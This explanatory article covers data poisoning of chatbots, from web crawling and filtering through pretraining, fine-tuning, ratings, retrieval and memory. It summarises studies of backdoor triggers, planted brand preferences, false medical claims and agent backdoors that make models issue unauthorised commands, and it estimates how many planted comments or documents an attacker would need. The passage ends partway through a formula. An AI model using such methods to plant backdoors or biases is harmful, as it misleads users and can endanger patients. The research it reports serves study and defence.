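# Poisoned Training Data and Manipulated Chatbot Answers

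## How outsiders' text can enter a chatbot

Data poisoning is the deliberate placing or altering of training examples so that a machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Early research dealt with simple classifiers. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how an attacker could lower a classifier's accuracy by flipping the labels on some training examples. The problem takes a new form with chatbots, because their developers collect most of the training text from the open web, where strangers wrote it. Someone who wants a chatbot to praise a product, repeat a political claim or give false medical advice may only need to post the right text in public.

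A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads and writes in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's first guesses are random, and each round of training adjusts the weights slightly until "right" or "around" becomes likely. OpenAI says the finished model keeps no copies of the sentences it was trained on, but *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites cases of models that reproduced articles word for word. Most training text leaves only a diffuse trace in the weights, and nobody can look up which document a given answer came from.

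### From web page to trained model

Work on a new model begins with a crawl, in which a program visits web pages and saves copies. Developers run their own crawlers and also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports that the training text for the company's flagship model exceeds 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl, OpenAI's crawler GPTBot, private datasets from third parties, user conversations and text that earlier OpenAI models wrote. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, plus datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code, data and models. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish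 research group, reports that it found no provider that had named the websites its crawlers visited.

Anyone who can publish on an open page can post text that a crawler may collect, and OpenAI says that posts on open forums and blogs may become training material. The person posting has little control over what happens to the text afterwards. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three conditions for the text to reach the training data: the page must accept text from strangers, the text must remain after software reduces the page to plain words, and the page must pass the developer's filters. In the open pipeline that Graf and colleagues studied, those filters apply rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses, then a language check, then a classifier that scores quality. Such filters judge whole pages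 and were not designed to recognise planted text. OpenAI says its own filters remove spam, among other things, but does not describe how.

A saved copy of a web page can remain in use after the page is deleted. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) dates that model's crawl from about 2018 to December 2025. For GPT-6 Astra, the dates are about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI does not explain why the second period begins before the company was founded. The two periods overlap by about seven years, so a page that a crawler saved in 2020 could have been used to train both models even if its owner deleted it in 2021. Whether OpenAI reused the same pages is not public.

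The next step is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole filtered corpus. It can take months. A planted claim that is still in the corpus slightly changes the weights that produce every answer, so everyone who uses the model is exposed for as long as it stays in service. Later training can weaken the effect. Graf and colleagues planted a brand preference in pretraining, and it weakened once they had turned their models into assistants. But a false belief might also pass from one model to the next, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones. The survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that errors and attack artefacts can reinforce themselves in this way when nobody records the provenance of the text (where it came from and who could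 have changed it).

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning turns it into a chatbot by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples or ratings. The examples are good answers to typical requests. OpenAI and its vendors create some of this material, partly with the help of experienced professionals. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker could infiltrate such outside contractors, and adds that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this less than that of planting text on the web.

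Next, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and further training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* describes this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though the page still refers to the old GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI*, the raters include paid trainers, testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, employees, and users whose settings allow it.

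*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) states that anyone on the web can reach pretraining data, whereas poisoning later stages requires access to part of the developer's pipeline. That seems right for example answers but is less clear for ratings, because the public can use the thumbs-up button under an answer. Anthropic's summary states that the company may train on a chat when the user submits feedback on it through such a button. The summary does not specify how much weight a single rating carries or what checks it must pass.

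### After release

After release, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. Text can still reach the chatbot, but it affects only the conversations in which it appears. Every conversation opens with a pre-prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The developer writes one, and a company that offers the model under its own name can add another.

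Outsiders' text can enter a chatbot more easily through retrieval than through training. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web, attaches the pages it finds to the question, and has the model answer from them. Anyone who wrote one of those pages has then contributed to the answer. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reports that OpenAI uses a separate crawler for search and does not train its models on what that crawler collects. Its training crawler may still visit the same pages.

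Some chatbots also remember facts about a user between conversations. Most of these facts come from the user, but some might come from a document or web page that the chatbot reads for the user. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites attacks on the long-term memory of agents, which are chatbots that can also take actions. Text that enters a user's memory this way affects only that user. Ordinary consumer chats may also be used to train a later model if the settings permit. OpenAI offers temporary chats that do not create memories and are not used for training.

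| Stage | Who outside the developer can add text | Does it change the model? | Users it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone who can publish or comment on an open page | Not yet | None yet | As long as someone keeps the saved copy |
| Filtering | Nobody; this stage removes text | Not yet | None yet | As long as the developer reuses the filtered set |
| Pretraining | Authors of whatever passed the filters | Yes | Everyone who uses the model | The model's life, though later training can weaken it |
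| Fine-tuning on example answers | Contractors, data vendors, authors of public datasets | Yes | Everyone who uses that version | Until retraining removes it |
| Training on ratings | Paid raters; users who send feedback or allow training on their chats | Yes | Everyone who uses that version | Until retraining removes it |
| Release | Companies that resell the model, through a pre-prompt | No | Those companies' customers | Until someone edits the pre-prompt |
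| Retrieval | Anyone whose page the search finds | No | People whose questions bring up the page | While the search still finds the page |
| Stored memory | The user; perhaps authors of documents the chatbot reads for that user | No | One user | Until the user or the provider deletes it |

Writers disagree on how much of this to call poisoning. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, includes tampering with what a model retrieves. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* treats data poisoning as interference with the training process, and slides by Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST likewise separate attacks during training from attacks during use. The narrower sense is useful in practice because it separates planted pages, which stop affecting answers once the search no longer finds them, from changes to a model's weights, which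 persist.

"LLM grooming" is a common term for publishing propaganda in bulk so that chatbots will absorb it in training or find it by search. The usual example is the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites.

### How researchers describe and measure poisoning

Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only in the presence of a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a situation. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists single tokens, whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers researchers have used. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

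An untriggered bias is a planted preference or false belief that can appear in any conversation on its subject. It matters more to ordinary users than a bias that needs a secret phrase, which they are unlikely to type by accident. It is easier to find because anyone who asks about the subject may bring it out. But it is also harder to recognize as planted, since a mild preference for one car maker looks like an opinion the model might have picked up anyway.

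There are two ways to state how much poison a training set contains. The poison rate is a share:

poison rate = poisoned tokens ÷ all training tokens

Poisoning can also be measured by the number of poisoned documents, which make up a smaller share of the training text as training sets grow. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, sufficed for one backdoor in models of several sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. They would make up roughly 0.000004% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, although this is a calculation and the largest model in the experiment trained on only 260 billion. An attacker who needs a fixed share of the training text, rather than a fixed number of documents, has to write more for every larger model, so how worried anyone should be about a given kind of attack depends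 greatly on which it requires.

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. For a backdoor it means little by itself, because a model that always misbehaved would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also record how often the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, and when the prompt contains only something similar to the trigger. An untriggered bias has to be compared with a model of the same size trained on clean data. Graf and colleagues found that, in 52% to 55% of cases, unpoisoned models fresh from pretraining already favoured the brand that the attacker was meant to promote, so only the excess over that share counts as an effect of the poison.

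### One false claim, four ways in

In an invented case, medicines A and B cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take them together, and someone wants chatbots to call the combination safe.

Suppose first that the attacker uses the web crawl, posting the claim on health forums and in comments under articles. Crawlers save some of those pages, and a few pass the filters. The model is then pretrained on text that names the two medicines alongside assurances of safety, which makes it more likely to produce the word "safe" when it writes about the pair. If the pair is obscure, little else in the corpus contradicts those assurances. Researchers call a subject with little reliable text a data void.

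An outsider's text would enter a chatbot more directly through a purchased fine-tuning set. Suppose a developer buys several thousand example answers to health questions, and one contractor has written a handful that say A and B go well together. These examples already have the form and tone of a chatbot's reply, so the model doesn't have to turn another kind of text into an answer.

Ratings work differently, by changing how often a model gives answers it already produces. Suppose a model usually warns about bleeding when asked a certain question, but occasionally leaves the warning out. Attackers use a group of accounts to ask the question many times and press thumbs-up whenever the warning is missing. If the developer trains on that feedback without catching the pattern, the model gives the warning less often.

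The last attacker publishes a web page instead of tampering with the training data. The page is laid out like a patient leaflet and comes up in a search for the two names. The model may base its answer on this page even if it learned the correct warning in training.

After each of these attacks, a patient who asks whether A and B are safe together gets a fluent, friendly yes. The wording may vary because there is some randomness in how a model picks its words, but the answer sounds equally sure each time because the assurance comes from the way the model writes. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* explains that a language model predicts plausible words and does not necessarily check them against a reliable source. After the first three attacks, the false answer comes from the model's weights, so there is no document to point to. After the fourth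 there may be a link, but the patient has to open it and recognize that the leaflet is fake. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, which covers one security company's account of planted support pages, notes that users may never visit the page and that a chatbot can merge several sources of unequal quality into what looks like a single verified fact.

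These attacks need different fixes. Removing the fake leaflet from the search results stops the attack that relies on it, but deleting the forum posts doesn't change a model that has already trained on them.

### The same answer without an attacker

The patient could also get that yes even if nobody planted it. The model may have guessed wrong, or learned from a forum where people sincerely believed the combination was harmless. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* distinguishes passive contamination of this kind from active poisoning, in which an attacker chooses text to induce a later behaviour. The difference is the writer's intention, which the patient cannot tell from the answer.

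Bias that the developer chose is different from poisoning by outsiders. According to Sadeddine and colleagues, the developer picks the training corpus and designs the pre-prompt, and so can bias a chatbot's answers, openly or quietly, without outside help. An employee might do the same without permission by altering training data or instructions that outsiders cannot reach. Either may harm users as much as poisoning does, but better filtering of web text would prevent neither. A slanted answer is not evidence of an outside attack until someone has ruled out both.

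The medicine example assumes that every attack works, which the evidence has to establish. For an attack to work, planted text must get through crawling and filtering in useful amounts, and then change what a finished chatbot tells people despite the later training meant to make it accurate. Another question is whether anyone can find it, either in the data or in the model. Researchers test this on planted models, which they have poisoned on purpose so that they know what there is to find. The evidence on whether this has already happened to chatbots in public use comes from reported incidents and from audits, which are structured tests of a finished model or public chatbot. The remaining questions are whether the patient would notice anything wrong and what developers tell that patient about where the answer came from.

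## Measurements of how much planted text reaches training data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already alter the training data, and examined the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a large dataset. They found two ways, one through expired web domains and one through Wikipedia.

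The domain attack works on datasets that list web addresses rather than the content itself. Most of the ten datasets in the study pair the address of an image with a caption, and people who train on them download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what people download from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought a few of these domains, returned only error messages, and logged over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private copy of one dataset, they replaced 1,000 of about 400 million images for each picture they targeted, and the image model they trained on it mislabelled 60% of the targeted pictures. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. The one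 suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalised version permanently. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of edit records and estimated that an attacker with good timing could have got text into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker below that figure.

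Six of the datasets now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether an image has changed, and the most popular download tool can check them. The check is optional, and it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the paper had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia shuffle the order in which it copies articles, or delay each snapshot so editors have time to undo malicious edits, but they do not report that Wikimedia did either.

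### Following a comment into the training data

These attacks miss most of what a chatbot reads. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain does not change the copies it already has. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training corpus. Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comments that strangers leave on ordinary web pages, and devised a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how many would reach a corpus like Dolma 3. It estimates a chance for each of the three conditions that planted text must meet, and multiplies them:

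chance of inclusion = chance that the page accepts outside text × chance that the text survives extraction × chance that the page passes the filters

Each chance applies only to the pages left from the previous step. For the first, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release for traces of comment software and found them on 3.4% of the pages. For the second, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of pages with planted ones, which were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Of these planted comments, 71.9% survived when a program extracted the page's text. Finally, they ran the pages through the Dolma 3 filters, and about 5.5% passed.

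| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English check | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues point out that this would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. That comparison assumes the attacker comments on every page that has comments.

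The filters did little to separate planted comments from real ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. One page passed the quality classifier with a comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia. The researchers also had a model revise planted comments over several rounds to help them pass the filters, but this made no significant difference, probably because a comment is only a small part of the page being filtered.

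### How many attempts an attacker would need

Graf and colleagues set their target at 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. At the 0.13% chance of inclusion they measured, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, the top of which allows for a chance of 0.025%, about a fifth of their estimate.

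Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comments. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is not many for someone using automated accounts.

But the estimate leaves out several obstacles. For example, a page that shows comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the number to try would rise to roughly 820,000, still within the range. This adjustment is rough because the separate count includes more pages with comments than the main sample has pages of any kind, and the paper does not reconcile the two.

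The estimate also does not account for moderation. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live websites, because that could have harmed the sites and their users. Instead, they replaced comments that each site had already let through, so no spam filter or moderator could remove the planted text. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate could be too high as a result. Common Crawl had also already saved every page in the sample. A real attacker's comment would be collected only if a crawler visited after the comment went up and before anyone deleted it.

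The target of 250 may also not apply to the planted comments, which averaged 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents averaged about 1,700 tokens. Nobody has shown that such short texts would plant the same backdoor, let alone a false belief.

All the filtering figures come from one public set of filters. Commercial developers' private crawlers and filters may let through far more comments or far fewer. So 0.13% is a reasonable estimate for a model trained on Dolma 3, if the comments stay up, but only a guess at the order of magnitude for a commercial chatbot.

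### Planted text in real training data

A little evidence comes from text that people actually put online. Nepenthes is a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that Common Crawl saved 53 pages from one such maze in 2025. The researchers then searched part of FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, where 36 of those pages could have ended up, and found one. FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985, even though its sentences made no sense.

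One page in 36 is about 3%, close to the 4% that HALFLIFE gives for a comment that is already on a saved page. The agreement is encouraging, but one page is too few to confirm a rate. The rate depends heavily on the filters and the kind of text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also tested faulty computer code from a tool called Poison Fountain, and 93.6% of it passed a rebuilt version of the filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code.

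Propaganda reaches Common Crawl in larger amounts. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. This is a tiny share, since a single monthly release holds roughly 2 billion items. DFRLab expects the pages to "almost certainly" skew future answers about Russian foreign policy. The count does not establish that, because it covers only the crawl and nobody has reported how many of the pages passed a developer's filters.

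To test whether planted text had reached a model's training data, DFRLab gave the opening of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model without assistant training, and checked whether it produced the rest. The model completed almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab correctly concludes that being in Common Crawl does not guarantee being in the training data, but the test cannot show that Meta filtered out the Doppelgänger pages, because a model can train on a page without memorising it. The test also could not determine whether Pravda's pages reach training data, because most of them are newer than the model.

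### Why advertisements do not get in

Graf and colleagues applied HALFLIFE to automated advertisements, which anyone can pay to place on thousands of websites at once, and found that they fail at the extraction step. A web page usually contains only an empty space for the advertisement, which a script fills when someone opens the page in a browser. Common Crawl does not run scripts, so it saves the space empty. The researchers examined more than 1 million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

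Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages with one that does. Most of the ad slots now filled, but 76% of them showed the advertisement in a sealed frame that keeps its words out of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was Google's suggested links or stray code rather than text from an advertiser.

Scripts have also hindered a real influence operation. DFRLab checked Glassbridge, a network of websites that Google has linked to Chinese public relations firms, and found many of its pages in Common Crawl. The pages it opened contained no article text because a script loads the articles. The network also circulates paid press releases that do not depend on scripts, and Llama completed one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word. The reassuring result therefore applies to automated advertisements but not to all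 paid content. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which a publisher normally has to approve.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite untidy web pages in cleaner prose after filtering them and before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects planted text. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed every filter, using between 257 and 310 pages for each kind. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

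Rewriting removed almost all of the artificial-looking poison. Strings of random characters, meant to make a model produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of pages. Word-for-word repetitions, meant to make a model reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0%. Another kind of poison paired a trigger with answers to harmful requests. The harmful content survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so most of those backdoors would have no trigger to activate them.

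Plain claims survived rewriting much more often, with statements that one company's products were better than another's remaining in 65.3% of pages. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve a text's meaning, including any false claims. If a developer added rewriting to the Dolma 3 filters, an attacker who wanted 250 surviving claims would have to try just under 300,000 pages instead of 190,000. Rewriting is therefore a poor defence against untriggered biases, though it works well against many backdoors.

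### Languages with little text online

Graf and colleagues suggest that poisoning is a particular concern for people who train models in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, because the same number of planted comments would make up a larger share of the training data. They did not measure this effect, and their experiment used filters that discard text not in English.

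Whether they are right depends on what makes an attack succeed. If it takes a fixed number of documents, an attacker needs just as many in a small language and has fewer pages to post them on. If planted text has to outweigh other text on the same subject, the attack is much easier in a small language. The second seems more likely for false claims, but researchers would have to train models in several languages to find out.

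Data from Wikipedia provide some indirect support. Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for 35 other language editions and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate was that 8.2% of articles could be poisoned, and the highest was 25.3%. They add that multilingual datasets often rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

A few publishers can also supply much of the text in a small language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. State media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025. These outlets publish openly, so this is not covert poisoning. Nor is all of it propaganda, since the state media pages in Māori, 6.8% of the total in that language, all come from editorially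 independent broadcasters. The figures do show how little other text there is in these small languages.

A language with plenty of text can have the same problem on particular subjects. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training corpus, for passages that match media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had put state media at 0.2% of Chinese pages, but they counted by web address, which misses copies on other sites. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, Waight and colleagues found match rates as high as 24%.

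## Experiments that poison pretraining data

Planted text that gets into a training corpus may still have no effect on the finished model. To test for an effect, researchers poison a corpus, train models on it from scratch and compare them with models trained on clean text. They add the poison directly, so all the results apply only to text that has already got past crawlers and filters.

Most of these models are small because training is expensive. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, or weights. The largest model in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, has 4 billion parameters, and a single pretraining run took four and a half days on 16 high-end chips. Larger models also normally train on more text, because a common rule for making good use of a computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter.

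### Gibberish after a trigger

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to poison pretraining and then check whether the effect survived in a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean example answers and clean preference data to train the models into chatbots. In one attack, the poison was invented chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. The finished chatbots produced gibberish up to 100% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger, and no more often than clean models when it didn't.

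Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a corpus by altering part of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of theirs. That argument is weaker for Dolma 3, because Wikipedia makes up a far smaller share of it. But the gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of their corpus, or 1 million tokens, was poisoned.

All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of documents. Souly and colleagues designed a larger experiment to separate the two. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus, each pairing a trigger with gibberish. They trained three models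 for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability that a language model gives to the average token. A perplexity of 100 means that the average token had about a 1% chance of coming next. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

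The 72 models were never trained into chatbots, so the experiment shows how many documents install this backdoor but not whether it would survive later training. Souly and colleagues tested survival with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with poisoned data until the trigger worked almost every time. They then trained it on clean text alone. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had spread the poison through the training data, but they had too few runs to say why.

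They also briefly fine-tuned poisoned copies of Pythia on German questions with English answers, which cut the attack's success rate almost to zero. The test was unusually favourable because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples that way.

### Preferences and false beliefs

Someone who wants a chatbot to mislead people needs it to give coherent answers, usually without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison could produce such answers, using 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. The poison favoured one side of each comparison, and in the factual ones that side was wrong. After later training, one poisoned chatbot said that Texas is smaller than California. At every model size tested, poisoned chatbots favoured the planted answers more than clean ones did. An untriggered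 bias can therefore survive later training when 0.1% of the corpus is poison, but Zhang and colleagues tested lower rates only with poison meant to make a chatbot produce gibberish.

Graf and colleagues did try lower rates. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Each model's training data included poison about one pair of brands, such as Boeing and Airbus. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured one brand, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to a test answer than to the same answer with the brand names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

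The table shows how many percentage points each poisoned model scored above a clean model of the same size, averaged over three pairs of brands.

| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.1% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.001% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
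| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Pretraining on poisoned data clearly made the models favour the attacker's brand. At the lowest poisoning rate, the largest model favoured it 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for the clean model. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect, especially in the two largest models, where a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference.

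The remaining difference in those two models is close to the smallest the test can detect. The test used 60 exchanges across the three pairs of brands, so 2.3 points is only one or two exchanges, and Graf and colleagues give no margin of error. But the fine-tuned models scored above their clean counterparts at all five sizes and all three poison rates. That suggests a small real effect, although the three rates at each size are compared with the same clean model, so the comparisons aren't independent.

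The scores before fine-tuning suggest that the number of poisoned tokens matters much more than their share of the training data for brand preferences too. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, a tenth of that share, the 709-million model trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1. Another pair of results is less favourable to an attacker, because about 600,000 tokens shifted the 150-million model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the 1.3-billion model by only 11.2. The comparison is rough, and the token counts are calculated from the model sizes and poisoning rates.

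In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical information into a copy of The Pile, a public training corpus. They targeted some medical concepts and left others alone as controls. A summary by AHRQ PSNet (2025), a US government site on patient safety, reports that even a small amount of misinformation could produce a harmful model.

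Alber and colleagues also counted how often each concept appears in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. An attacker in the invented case of medicines A and B would therefore probably face less competition from accurate text than one spreading false claims about strokes.

To limit the harm, Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers instead of its training data. Their program compares medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which medicine treats which disease. The check does not rely on what the model learned, so poisoned training data cannot corrupt it. But it only works for relationships in the database. If the database recorded that taking two medicines together causes bleeding, the program could flag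 an answer that called the combination safe. The method is also of little use for brand preferences, since no database records which car maker is better.

### Unauthorised commands

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in agents that write computer commands. A trigger was meant to make the agent issue an unauthorised command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages: example answers, preference data, and practice on computer tasks that a program could mark.

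They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after planting the poison. For each test prompt, they let the agent answer 32 times and recorded both how often a single answer contained the command and how often at least one of the 32 did. These are the averages of three runs after all the later training:

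| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, single try | Ordinary trigger, best of 32 | Rare trigger, single try | Rare trigger, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned agents almost never issued it without the trigger. The poisoned agents also performed as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

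The backdoor grew stronger with model size on average, but results varied widely between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the best-of-32 measure. The trend also did not hold in separate runs with less poison. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger into models of each size, and the best-of-32 rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from smallest to largest. There was only one run per size, and the larger models were also trained on more clean text. These runs are too few to overturn the trend, but it is well supported only at a poison rate of 0.1%.

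Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, the number that had been enough to make models produce gibberish. The attack success rate was 0% in all five runs. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, because Hu's documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens instead of 1,680, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much poison. When document lengths differ this much, it is fairer to compare similar numbers of tokens.

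### Half a million tokens in three settings

Each of these studies includes a model trained on about half a million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 to make a model produce gibberish. Graf and colleagues used about 520,000 to plant a brand preference in their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues used 500,000 in a 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger.

| | Gibberish | Brand preference | Unauthorised command |
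|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested with this amount | 13 billion parameters | 1.3 billion | 4 billion |
| Share of its training text | 0.00016% | 0.001% | 0.0005% |
| Trigger | Yes | No | Yes |
| After pretraining | Perplexity rose by over 200 | +11.2 points | 0.1% of prompts, best of 32 |
| After later training | Not tested | +2.3 points | 1.4% of prompts, best of 32; 0.07% of single tries |

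The gibberish attack worked reliably, but only in models that had not been trained as chatbots. The brand preference was clear after pretraining but had become faint after fine-tuning. The agent still issued the command after later training, but very rarely. Hu and colleagues tested it 32 times on each of 1,000 prompts, so 1.4% means that it issued the command at least once on 14 prompts. In all, it did so in about 22 of 32,000 tries. The exact 1.4% figure means little, because it comes from a single run and a run with twenty times as much poison gave a lower rate, 0.8%.

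The ordinary trigger might have worked better, since its effect was far stronger at 0.1%, but Hu and colleagues did not test it in the 4-billion-parameter model with half a million tokens. In the two smaller models, that amount had no detectable effect after all the later training.

### Why the preference faded and the command survived

Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed most of the planted effect, while Hu and colleagues concluded that theirs persisted through the whole of later training. At half a million tokens, much of this disagreement comes from how they measured success. If an agent has the same chance p of issuing the command on every try, then

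chance of at least one command in 32 tries = 1 − (1 − p)^32

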